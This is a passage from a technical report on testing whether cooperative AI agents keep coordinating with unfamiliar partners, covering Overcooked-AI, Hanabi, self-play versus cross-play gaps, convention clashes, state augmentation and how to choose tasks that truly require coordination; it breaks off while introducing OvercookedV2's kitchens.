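# Testing Whether AI Agents Keep Coordinating with Unfamiliar Partners in Long Cooperative Tasks

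## The problem and the games used to study it

Cooperative agents are programs that share a task with a partner, which may be another program or a person. Developers commonly train an agent by having it practise with a copy of itself, and it often learns to work very well with that copy. Researchers who study unfamiliar partners examine what happens when a different partner replaces the copy, and whether the two keep coordinating through a long task.

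Coordination often breaks down in mundane ways. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make onion soup in a small kitchen. In a kitchen with two pots, an agent trained with a copy of itself used only the top pot, which works if its partner does the same. Human players used both, so while the human filled the bottom pot, the agent stood idle, waiting for the human to deliver a soup from the top one.

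Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, saw something similar when they played with the agents that Carroll's team had put online. Even in the simplest kitchen, a person could cause an agent to get stuck by leaving plates on several counters. The agent stood in a corner or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion, although it had every skill needed to make the next soup.

### Sustained coordination and robustness to partners

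This report takes its names for the two abilities it covers from *Evaluating Multi-Agent Coordination Abilities in Large Language Models* (Agashe, Fan and Wang, 2023), in which language models such as GPT-4 played cooperative games. The paper defines *sustained coordination* as the ability of agents to keep collaborating and adapting their actions over an extended period, and *robustness to partners* as an agent's ability to adjust to new or unseen partners.

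They used Overcooked games of 400 *timesteps*, rounds in which both players act at once. They paired the GPT-4 agent with a second copy of itself to test sustained coordination, and with a model of human play to test robustness. In most kitchens, the GPT-4 agent matched or beat the trained agents they compared it with. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the same study, ran the comparison under the more common names self-play and cross-play.

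Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner and sustaining coordination over a long task need separate tests because an agent can do one without the other. Two copies of a rigid agent can repeat a single routine for 400 timesteps without error, but their score doesn't show how well either would work with a stranger. An agent can also work well with almost any partner for the first few soups, then get stuck once the counters have filled up with items its routine never had to handle.

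The 2023 design only partly distinguishes these cases. An agent paired with a copy of itself has little to adapt to, although adapting is half of the definition. When an agent scores low with the human model, the total doesn't show whether the pair never coordinated or coordinated at first and stalled later. Each soup earns 20 points, so a pair that delivers eight soups gets a return of 160 whether it delivers them at an even pace or delivers them all in the first 250 timesteps, after which the cooks block each other in a corridor until time runs out.

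### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. An *episode* is one complete game, its *horizon* is the number of timesteps in it, and its *return* is the total reward the team earns. The *partner* is whoever controls the other player.

Overcooked and the card game Hanabi are both *common-payoff* games, meaning that every player receives the same reward. Carroll and colleagues use two toy games to show why a shared reward makes an unfamiliar partner more of a problem. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but its opponent blunders and it gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 points, assuming its partner will choose well, but the partner chooses badly and they each get 1.

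A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to divide the work or to signal, and it helps only if both partners follow it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Either works if both robots choose it, but each training run settles on one by chance, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Such private conventions are one reason agents fail with unfamiliar partners, but not the only one.

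Researchers usually describe such games as *decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes* (Dec-POMDPs), which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) set out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. At each timestep, the game is in some state *s*, and each agent sees only its own observation of that state and chooses an action based on its observation history. The state and the agents' joint action **a** determine the probability of each possible next state and a single reward *R*(*s*, **a**) that the whole team shares. For two agents with policies π¹ and π², the expected return over *T* timesteps is *J*(π¹, π²) = E[Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, **a**ₜ)].

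*Self-play* (SP) means training or testing an agent with a copy of itself as partner. If training run A produces a pair of policies, its self-play return is *J*(π¹_A, π²_A). *Cross-play* (XP) means testing agents from separate training runs together. Pairing agents from runs A and B gives the cross-play return *J*(π¹_A, π²_B). The *SP-XP gap* is the average self-play return minus the average cross-play return.

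The test is called *inter-seed cross-play* when A and B are runs of the same training method that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training). *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls a high score on this test necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. An agent that can't work with another run of its own training method is unlikely to work with anyone else, but a truly unfamiliar partner comes from a different method.

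### Overcooked-AI

In Overcooked-AI, the research version of the game, the cooks put three onions in a pot, the soup cooks for 20 timesteps, and then someone puts it on a plate and carries it to the serving area. Each delivered soup gives the team 20 points. A cook carries one object at a time, so every soup takes at least three trips with an onion and one with a plate. At each timestep, a player moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or chooses "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the player. For example, it can take an onion from a dispenser or set one down on a counter. The dispensers never run out.

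A *layout* is one kitchen map. Carroll and colleagues designed five, and each poses its own coordination problem:

- **Cramped Room** is a small shared space where the cooks easily bump into each other. Either one could make a soup alone, so the difficulty is mostly about movement.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** puts one cook in a better position to fill the pots and the other in a better position to deliver. The pair does best if each takes the job that suits its side. This is the kitchen where the agent stood waiting at the top pot.
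- **Coordination Ring** makes the cooks travel between the bottom left and top right corners of a loop. They have to settle on a direction or learn to give way.
- **Forced Coordination** removes the collisions, but neither cook can serve a dish without the other. Everything depends on handing over the right object in time.
- **Counter Circuit** rewards a trick that is easy to miss: passing onions across the central counter to the pot beats carrying them all the way around.

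Both players see the whole kitchen. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that any coordination problem must therefore come from the partner's behaviour. That makes the game easy to interpret but leaves out much of what makes cooperation hard elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2, which restricts what each cook can see and adds recipes that only one of them may know.

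The original five kitchens are still the standard test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, but the setup varies. The horizon is often 400 timesteps, but Zhang and colleagues had people play for 200, so the returns aren't directly comparable. The recipe rules have also loosened, and a soup now takes up to three ingredients, according to the software's download page, PyPI's *Overcooked-AI*.

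### Hanabi

Hanabi is the other standard game. Unlike Overcooked-AI, it hides part of the game state from each player. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. Two to five players hold four or five cards each and see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5.

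Players take turns, so a timestep here is one player's move. A player can do one of three things:

- Give a hint, which means naming a colour or a number and pointing out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. A hint costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of three lives.

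The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, and zero if it loses all three lives.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell everyone the colour and number of every card they need to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a teammate points out your only red card when they could have given a different hint, they probably mean that you can play it. Such inferences depend on both players reasoning alike. Agents that practise with copies of themselves develop stranger codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. When Bard and colleagues mixed agents from separate training runs, the teams scored barely above zero.

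### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research traditions study unfamiliar partners, and they ask for different things.

In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent joins teammates it doesn't know. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken, but Stone, Kaminka and colleagues gave the standard statement of it in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They describe strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. The strangers don't know who has a phone or first aid training, and they may not share a language, but they have to divide up the work at once.

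Their proposed test draws a team that can do the task from a pool of competent agents, removes one member at random, and puts the agent under test in the empty place. It does the same with a rival agent, repeats this over many tasks and teams, and compares the two agents' total scores. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that the agent cannot control its teammates or coordinate with them beforehand, though all of them share a common objective.

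In *zero-shot coordination*, designers must choose a training method that lets their agents coordinate with agents trained separately by others. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several firms that build self-driving cars independently. The firms can agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces, and their cars must cope when they meet. The best method is different here because the partner is also designed to be easy to coordinate with.

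A game with ten levers illustrates the gap between self-play (SP) and cross-play (XP) scores. Two players each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. The nine are unlabeled, so strangers can't single one out. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point when paired with a copy of itself. Two agents from separate training runs match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points and an SP-XP gap of 0.89.

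Treutlein and colleagues use this game to distinguish the two traditions. An ad hoc agent looks for the *best response*, the policy that earns the most with a given partner or group of partners. With a group of self-play agents, the best response is to pick among the nine levers at random, which earns 0.11 on average. A zero-shot agent pulls the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both players can single out, and it earns 0.9 with another agent that reasons the same way. It earns nothing with the self-play agents, which never pull that lever, so its score depends on which partners the evaluator chooses.

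The distinction between the traditions has since become less clear. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all teammates have identical rewards. Hu and colleagues assumed a policy that stays fixed after training, whereas some OvercookedV2 kitchens require two strangers to work out a signal during the game. Chirra and colleagues found in November 2026 that the best cross-play scores there now come from language models that write the policy as a program. Zhang and colleagues also apply the term "zero-shot coordination" to play with humans, who never agreed to any training method. Today the term seems to be used mostly in this looser sense, to mean cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first.

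### What an evaluator has to choose

The choice of task limits what any later result can show about coordination. If one cook can do everything in a kitchen game, a good score may only show that the agent cooks well and that its partner stayed out of the way.

The return is the obvious measure, and every Overcooked paper can report it, but as the eight-soup example showed, it doesn't indicate when the work got done. Evaluating sustained coordination requires one measure that tracks the game over time and another that shows whether the agent changed its behaviour to suit the partner.

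The partners can be agents from separate training runs, agents built to behave in unusual ways, real people, or *proxy humans*, which are models of human play that stand in for people. Researchers usually make a proxy human by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. Proxy humans are cheap and never get tired, but unlike people, they don't learn during the game.

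Finally, an agent may score lower with a human than with its own copy for reasons other than poor coordination. Carroll and colleagues accounted for this by training an agent directly with the simulated human it would later face and treating its score as the gold standard. That score was lower than what self-play agents earned with their own copies. The simulated human was a weaker cook than those copies, so no partner, however adaptable, could have made up all of the difference.

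## Why agents trained with themselves fail with strangers

Carroll and colleagues argued that training agents only with other AI agents won't produce good teammates, even though agents trained this way have done well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. They reasoned that a partner's mistake in a cooperative game does harm, unlike an opponent's mistake in a competitive game.

### Why success in Go says little about teamwork

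Their argument uses the two toy games from the previous section, drawn as trees. In each game, the agent goes left or right, and then a human chooses left or right.

In the competitive tree, the human can hold the agent to less than 3 points if the agent goes left, but must give it either 3 or 7 if it goes right. The agent therefore goes right and expects 3, and if the human makes a mistake, it gets 7 instead.

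In the cooperative tree, the agent goes left because the outcome worth 8 is on that side, and it counts on the human to choose the branch that leads to it. The human's other branch leads to 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

The same holds for any game of this shape. The agent receives reward *r*(*a*, *b*) when it chooses *a* and the other player then chooses *b*. The competitive agent picks the *a* with the highest min_*b* *r*(*a*, *b*), so the 3 it expects is the least it can get, whatever its opponent does. The cooperative agent picks the *a* with the highest max_*b* *r*(*a*, *b*), so the 8 it expects is the most it can get. The cooperative agent ignored the possible reward of 1 because it assumed that its partner would avoid that outcome.

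A Go program can therefore be wrong about how people play and still beat them. Only perfect play guarantees the floor on its results, and trained agents only approach perfect play, but an opponent's errors still tend to help them. An agent that is wrong about its human teammates has no such protection. Mixed teams of humans and AI agents had also done well in Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was due more to the AI's individual skill than to coordination.

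A wrong expectation also does damage when nobody blunders. From the agent's side, the partner is part of the environment. If the partner follows policy π², the probability that the agent's action *a*¹ leads from state *s* to state *s*′ is

P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*¹) = Σ π²(*a*² | *s*) P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*¹, *a*²),

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions *a*². A new partner changes π², and with it the way the whole kitchen seems to respond. One of the conference reviewers of Carroll and colleagues made this point when they likened training with the wrong collaborator to having "a wrong transition kernel", meaning wrong rules for what follows from each action. The reviewer therefore found it unsurprising that a faithful human model helps. Another objected that researchers in human-robot interaction had long since stopped assuming that humans act optimally. Both had a point, but nobody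 had yet measured how much the assumption costs agents trained by modern self-play.

### What the failures look like in a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues give an example from Asymmetric Advantages that closely matches the cooperative tree. A human stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, it would be faster for the human to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human seems to be heading for a plate. An agent that expects optimal play assumes the human will turn around and keeps heading for its own plate dispenser, so both end up fetching plates and neither fetches the onion.

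The agents that trained with copies of themselves had other rigid habits besides the reliance on one pot:

- In Coordination Ring, they usually expected everyone to travel in one direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, on any given part of the task. Humans had no such preference. The agents bumped into them and kept bumping until the human gave way.
- In Cramped Room, an agent carrying a soup insisted on moving right and then down to the serving area, even with a human standing in the top right corner. Going down first would have avoided the human at the cost of an extra step. People eventually learned to keep out of the corner.

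An agent trained with a model of human play was more flexible in the ring. When it carried a plate, it took the shortest path even if a human was in the way, but when it carried onions, it tended to adapt to the human's route.

Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation, and the behaviour alone doesn't reveal its cause. An agent that keeps walking into a human may never have learned to move well, or it may have learned to but never encountered a cook standing in that spot. It may also rely on a convention for avoiding collisions that its own copy follows and the human doesn't.

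### Poor training, unfamiliar states and incompatible conventions

Gessler and colleagues distinguish these three causes of a low cross-play score.

Poor training means that a run was unstable or settled on a mediocre strategy. The problem isn't specific to coordination, and it usually lowers the self-play score too. Carroll's team seem to have encountered it in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where their self-play agent scored higher with the simulated human than with its own copy in one of the two starting positions. They concluded that the human's side of that kitchen was hard to learn by self-play.

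Agents that work very well with their own copies can fail in states they never encountered in training. Even if two agents have the same plan, a difference in their timing or their path around a counter can put one of them in such a state, where its behaviour may make no sense.

Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game to isolate this problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of *N* buttons, which lights one of 2*N* bulbs that Bob can see. With buttons and bulbs numbered from zero, button *a* lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. An even bulb therefore always means a cat and an odd bulb a dog, whichever button Alice pressed. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

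Ten pairs trained by self-play did well together, but the agents often failed when they swapped partners. For example, a Bob whose Alice always pressed button 0 has only seen bulbs 0 and 1. When a new Alice presses button 3 and bulb 7 lights up, he has no experience to go on, although the rules make the answer plain. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. Bob only needed wider experience, because the players had no convention to agree on.

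The Cat-Dog game looks similar but poses a real coordination problem. In the version from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), Alice again sees the pet and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can leave a light off, turn it on, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or quit for 1 point. Bob can guess, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quit for 0.5.

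The conventions "on means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, and each earns 10 points if both players use it. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play and then mixed the partners. About half of the combinations earned 10 points and the rest lost 10, so the average was around zero. Removing the barrier would have earned 5 points (10 − 5) with any sensible partner.

Each Bob had seen the light on and off many times but had learned a meaning that half of the Alices didn't share, so more experience with the light wouldn't have helped. If he had practised with equal numbers of both kinds of Alice, the light would have given him no information. A guess would have earned (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average, so he would have done better to quit for 0.5. Alice would have done better to give up a signal that works perfectly with her own copy and pay for the barrier.

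Hu and colleagues' training method leads to that solution by making each agent interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so a free signal carries no information. Their agents earned 5 points in every combination. Practising with a random partner solved the Button Game, but it fails here. Alice learns to quit for 1 point because showing the pet to someone who guesses at random doesn't help.

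Agents can also adopt clashing conventions without self-play. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave the Cat-Dog game to language models and told them they would be scored with independently developed partners. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as meaning cat, GPT-5.2 treated it as meaning dog, and each described its choice as natural. Scores between different models fell well below the safe 5 points. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2, so the problem has not simply faded with newer models.

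### How much of the gap comes from unfamiliar states

Gessler and colleagues then asked which of these games Overcooked resembles. They trained ten agents with different random seeds by ordinary self-play in each of the five original kitchens. They trained another ten by self-play from unusual starting positions, a procedure they call *state augmentation*:

1. Every pairing of the ten agents plays a number of episodes.
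2. The program saves every tenth state from these episodes in a shared pool.
3. Each agent trains with its own copy as usual, except that every episode starts from a random state in the pool.
4. The cycle runs ten times, with a new pool each time.

Both groups trained for the same number of timesteps, and each agent trained only with itself as its partner. The table gives the average return for each pairing over 500 episodes, with standard deviations. The last column is calculated from the two gaps.

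| Kitchen | Ordinary SP | Ordinary XP | Gap | Augmented SP | Augmented XP | Gap | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 ± 1 | 257 ± 2 | 2 | 259 | 255 ± 6 | 4 | none |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 ± 1 | 278 ± 1 | 0 | 277 ± 1 | 276 ± 1 | 1 | none |
| Coordination Ring | 214 ± 8 | 96 ± 72 | 118 | 269 ± 44 | 198 ± 50 | 71 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 ± 1 | 138 ± 70 | 61 | 200 ± 2 | 193 ± 21 | 8 | 87% |
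| Counter Circuit | 163 ± 14 | 59 ± 57 | 104 | 184 ± 15 | 140 ± 38 | 44 | 58% |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage largely explains the gap. Their method nearly closes the gap in Forced Coordination, but more than two fifths of it remains in Counter Circuit and most of it remains in Coordination Ring, although they write that the method nearly closes it in all the kitchens.

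But the gap between self-play and cross-play scores understates the improvement, because state augmentation raised both. In Coordination Ring, cross-play more than doubled, from 96 to 198, but self-play also rose by 55 points, so the change in the gap reflects only about half of the cross-play improvement. Compared with the *original* self-play score of 214, the augmented agents made up 86% of the shortfall. The same calculation gives 90% for Forced Coordination and 78% for Counter Circuit, which makes the paper's claim look much better.

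The higher self-play scores also make the cross-play results harder to interpret. Some of the augmented agents in Coordination Ring found a faster routine worth around 300 points, while others stayed near the old level. When a fast agent meets a slow one, the pair may fall short of the fast agent's self-play score simply because its partner is less skilled. Some of the remaining 71-point gap may therefore reflect uneven training rather than incompatible conventions. Similarly, some of the gain in cross-play may come from agents cooking better in general, not from handling strangers better.

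The worst pairings improved most clearly. In Forced Coordination, some pairs of ordinary agents delivered less than one soup per episode on average. No pair of augmented agents failed completely in any kitchen.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on how the agents were trained. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also trained self-play agents with ten seeds, and found gaps of 66 in Cramped Room, 246 in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination and 126 in Counter Circuit. Its Cramped Room agents scored 253 in self-play, almost the same as the 259 scored by Gessler's agents, but 187 in cross-play, where Gessler's scored 257. The percentages in the table therefore describe one training setup, and there is no reason to expect the same ones in others.

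### Whether the starting positions carry conventions

The pool of starting positions comes from games between the same agents that the evaluators later test together. Gessler and colleagues argue that the agents cannot form shared conventions because two different agents never train together. This rules out the most direct way for conventions to form, but they may still form indirectly.

A saved state can have both cooks halfway around the ring, facing clockwise and holding onions, or, in Counter Circuit, onions waiting on the central counter. The easiest way to continue from such a state is often to keep following the routine that produced it. All ten agents practise from the same pool of saved states, and their games then supply the next pool. Over ten cycles, their habits could become more alike. Some of the improvement would then come from these shared habits and wouldn't carry over to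 games with an outsider.

Even without such drift, the agents practice on positions much like those they will face in the test. Companies that develop agents separately couldn't arrange this practice. The procedure is good for diagnosing why agents fail, but it is weaker evidence of how the augmented agents would do with real strangers.

In OvercookedV2's kitchens, where the cooks must signal to each other, state augmentation left gaps of at least 138 points in five out of six cases. Those gaps should have shrunk more if agents easily learned conventions from snapshots of other agents' games. But a direction of travel is probably much easier to pick up from a snapshot than the meaning of a signal, so agents may still learn conventions this way in Coordination Ring.

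A direct test would train two groups of ten agents, each with its own pool, and pair agents across the groups. If agents scored as well with the other group as with their own, shared habits could not explain the improvement. The test would also fix a statistical weakness, which is that ten agents sharing a pool do not count as ten independent training runs.

### A rival reading that blames conventions

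In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) also shrank the gap in Overcooked, but they attribute the gap to conventions. They used ordinary self-play with a much larger *entropy bonus*, a training term that encourages an agent to keep its choices random. After training, the agent always takes the action to which its policy assigns the highest probability.

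As the researchers increased the bonus, cross-play scores in Overcooked approached self-play scores. In some kitchens, cross-play kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, while the researchers knew of no earlier Overcooked study that had used more than 0.1. In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a coefficient of 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45.

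Forkel and colleagues also prove, for an idealised version of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, and that this policy treats interchangeable options, such as "on means cat" and "on means dog", equally. In a Cat-Dog game with a 3-point penalty for removing the barrier, their agents learned to remove it. With an 8-point penalty, removing it would still have been better, but the agents quit because the bonus made Bob too unreliable for Alice to risk those points.

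So the bonus can solve a problem that is purely about conventions. But it also makes both copies explore more during training, so they see many more states. The Overcooked result therefore fits either explanation.

The two readings may be closer than they seem. In the original Overcooked kitchens, conventions seem to cause much of their harm by leading to positions that the partner has never seen, which would explain why practising those positions helps so much. For example, Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies, and moving clockwise or counterclockwise is a convention. But each cook can see the other coming, and an agent that has practised head-on meetings can step back. In the Cat-Dog game, by contrast, Bob cannot learn what the light means by watching it.

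It isn't clear how many conventions separate self-play runs produce. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes distinct conventions among self-play agents in Overcooked, but *PopGen* (2026) reports that separate runs often collapse into just a few. In a simpler game with four possible meeting points, only one of five groups of four agents covered all four points, and in another, all four agents chose the same point. Two sets of agents trained the same way can therefore differ a good deal in how much their conventions clash.

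### Whether a human model helps only by adding noise

The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained with a behaviour-cloned human model did better than self-play agents, both with a proxy human and, less strongly, with real people. The agents may have learned something about humans, but Carroll and colleagues mention another possibility. The human model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes the agent to a wider variety of states. That variety might account for the whole benefit, whether or not the model resembles a person.

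They thought this unlikely, and gave two pieces of evidence against it. One came from population-based training, in which several agents train with each other and the weakest are periodically replaced by altered copies of the best. This method should make agents more robust than self-play does, but the agents trained this way had much the same trouble with humans. This is rather weak evidence, because the population had only three agents, which could easily have developed shared habits.

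The other came from a planning program and is more convincing. At every timestep, the planner works out a near-optimal joint plan from the current state, makes the first move, and then plans again, so it can plan from any state. Its score still dropped sharply with the proxy human, in large part, it seems, because its plans assumed an optimal partner and the proxy human was much slower. A wrong prediction about the partner can therefore lower the score even with complete state coverage, as in the cooperative game tree. But the planner was so slow that Carroll and colleagues could run it in only two kitchens, for 100 timesteps at a time.

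Gessler's result makes the noise explanation more plausible than it seemed in 2019. The team trained agents only with copies of themselves and without human data, yet a wider range of starting positions recovered much of the lost cross-play score. The test partners were other self-play agents, though, so the result doesn't show that the human model had helped for the same reason. Training with the human model hadn't covered everything either, since the agents Carroll's team trained that way were among those Gessler's team found getting stuck when people left plates on the counters.

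Kang and colleagues' comparison of training methods comes closer to testing the explanation. One method, E3T, trains an agent with a partner that acts partly at random. Another, CEC, trains an agent across many kitchens, which is very nearly the experiment Carroll and colleagues said they would like to run. The table shows the average cross-play returns.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Partly random partner (E3T) | Many kitchens (CEC) |
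|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 165 | 219 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 98 | 175 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 105 | 81 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 38 | 52 |

Training with a noisy partner that does not model human behavior helped a lot in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, made little difference in Counter Circuit, and apparently hurt performance somewhat in Cramped Room. Training across many kitchens helped in every layout, although only slightly in Counter Circuit, and used 100 times as many training steps. Both comparisons are confounded because E3T, the method that uses the noisy partner, also learns to predict its partner's actions, and because each method was tested with other runs of itself.

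Noise and variety can evidently produce some of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues credited to the human model. To find out how much, an experimenter could train one agent with a human model and another with an equally noisy partner that doesn't resemble a person, then pair each agent with the same people. If the first agent did better, the model's resemblance to humans would have to be part of the reason.

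## Choosing a task that requires coordination

An agent can fail with an unfamiliar partner because the pair reaches a state the agent has never seen, or because the two follow conflicting conventions. The task largely determines which of these failures a test can reveal, and some tasks reveal neither.

### What to look for in a task

A suitable task has at least two good strategies that fail when mixed. If only one strategy works well, any two well-trained agents will follow it, and a high cross-play score shows only that both learned the game. Hayler and colleagues found this problem in Tiny Hanabi, a toy game with a small table of payoffs, where only one pair of policies earned the top score of 10. They made the payoffs symmetric, so their version has two mirror-image conventions that earn the same score, plus a safe option for agents that can't tell which convention their partner uses.

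Kang and colleagues used a task with many more conventions. Four agents start in the centre of a 5×5 grid, and each must reach a different one of four goals, so there are 4! = 24 ways to assign the goals. Self-play agents earned 990 points with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

The task should also make partners need each other's information. When both can see everything, each can work out a good joint plan from the current state and carry out its half. Restricting their view doesn't necessarily create that need, because an agent may be able to infer the missing facts from what it does see, or manage without them. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) ran diagnostics on popular cooperative benchmarks and found that agents rarely had to infer hidden information and coordinate on it to succeed.

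Finally, a memorised list of actions should not be enough to do well.

### Why a memorised sequence can solve a game with a fixed start

Suppose a game always starts in the same state *s*₀, and the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. The team's first joint action **a**₀ then determines the next state *s*₁, **a**₁ determines *s*₂, and so on to the end. The return *G* therefore depends only on the sequence of joint actions (**a**₀, …, **a**_*T*−1).

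A policy that watches the game, and perhaps acts partly at random, produces each possible sequence with some probability *p*. Its expected return is

*J*(π) = Σ *p*(sequence) *G*(sequence) ≤ max *G*(sequence),

because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. So at least one fixed sequence does as well as the best policy. To follow it, each agent needs to know only the timestep and which player it is.

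In the original Overcooked, the cooks always start in the same places and nothing in the kitchen happens by chance. Two agents could therefore get the best possible score by working through 400 memorised moves without looking at the kitchen.

Those agents would perform very poorly with an unfamiliar partner, since one blocked step would disrupt all the later ones. An evaluator would measure a large SP-XP gap, but it would come from memorisation, so a large gap does not prove that a task tests coordination.

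One way to check whether a task requires coordination is to train agents that receive no observations. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that such "blind" agents still earned non-trivial returns in several configurations of MaBrax, where agents jointly control simulated robots. The paper treats brittle conventions as a sign that the benchmark may be badly designed, which seems too strong for tests with unfamiliar partners. The Cat-Dog game is useful for these tests because it produces brittle conventions in self-play.

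Random starting positions stop an agent from relying on the memorised sequence, because it has to look at where it is. They don't force it to pay attention to its partner, so the other two conditions still matter.

### Kitchens that don't separate the agents

Gessler and colleagues found that plain self-play agents had gaps of only 2 points in Cramped Room and 0 in Asymmetric Advantages. They suspect that these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies, so separate training runs end up with compatible ones. A new training method therefore has almost no gap to reduce there. Kang and colleagues left Asymmetric Advantages out of their main results because nearly every method did well in it.

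Forced Coordination is harder to judge because the published results seem to conflict. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested self-play and six methods designed for unfamiliar partners. They concluded that neither Forced Coordination nor Asymmetric Advantages separated the methods, and that self-play did well in both. But Gessler and colleagues measured a self-play gap of 61 in Forced Coordination, and Kang and colleagues measured one of 190.

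Differences between the partners probably explain part of the disagreement. Gessler and colleagues paired self-play agents with other self-play agents, which can be rigid about timing. Wang and colleagues used 20 partners, including some less skilled versions, that they had trained to favour various behaviours. An agent might work well with many of these partners and still get stuck with another self-play agent.

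The scoring differs too. Gessler and colleagues averaged the returns of all pairings. Wang and colleagues divided each return by what an agent trained specifically for that partner could earn, then took the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. Leaving out the bottom quarter can hide many failures. Suppose every pairing in Gessler's test had earned either 199 points or nothing. For the average to be 138, about 31% of the pairings must have earned nothing. Dropping the top and bottom quarters would raise the average to about 176, so the shortfall from 199 would shrink from 61 points to 23.

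The two teams also asked different questions. Gessler and colleagues tested whether self-play agents lose points with strangers, while Wang and colleagues tested whether the kitchen could rank seven methods. Kang and colleagues' results show how much the ranking depends on the setup. In their Forced Coordination tests, each method played with other runs of itself, so a method that produced weak cooks also gave them weak partners. Average cross-play returns ranged from 10 for the self-play method to 160 for their own, but this wide spread may not come only from differences in skill with strangers. MEP, for example, scored 43 in cross-play and only 38 in self-play, so its problem was evidently not limited to strangers.

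A kitchen's reputation for requiring coordination is therefore a poor guide. It would be safer to train a few plain self-play agents first and test them with the same partners and score as the real test.

Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity of the methods' scores to how little the cooks share. Forced Coordination puts the onions and plates on one side and the pots and serving area on the other, so there are few ways to divide the work. In a variant called Bothway Coordination, both cooks can reach onions and pots, so they have more to coordinate. In another kitchen, Blocked Corridor, the passage between the two halves is only wide enough for one cook. The methods' scores differ more in both of these kitchens.

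Scores also spread out when Wang and colleagues added recipes to three of the old kitchens. They recommend making the task itself more complex, but I would be careful with that advice.

A harder recipe also separates good cooks from bad ones, so a wider spread of scores alone doesn't mean the kitchen tests coordination better.

### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to meet the conditions that the original kitchens do not meet. In their experiments, each cook sees only two cells in every direction and starts in a random place. Only one cook can see the display that shows which of two recipes to make, and the recipe can change after every delivery.

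The team loses 20 points for each wrong dish. Without this penalty, a cook with access to all the equipment could score points by ignoring its partner and alternating between the two recipes. The penalty reduces that strategy's average score to zero.

There are three classes of kitchen, each with a simpler and a more complex version:

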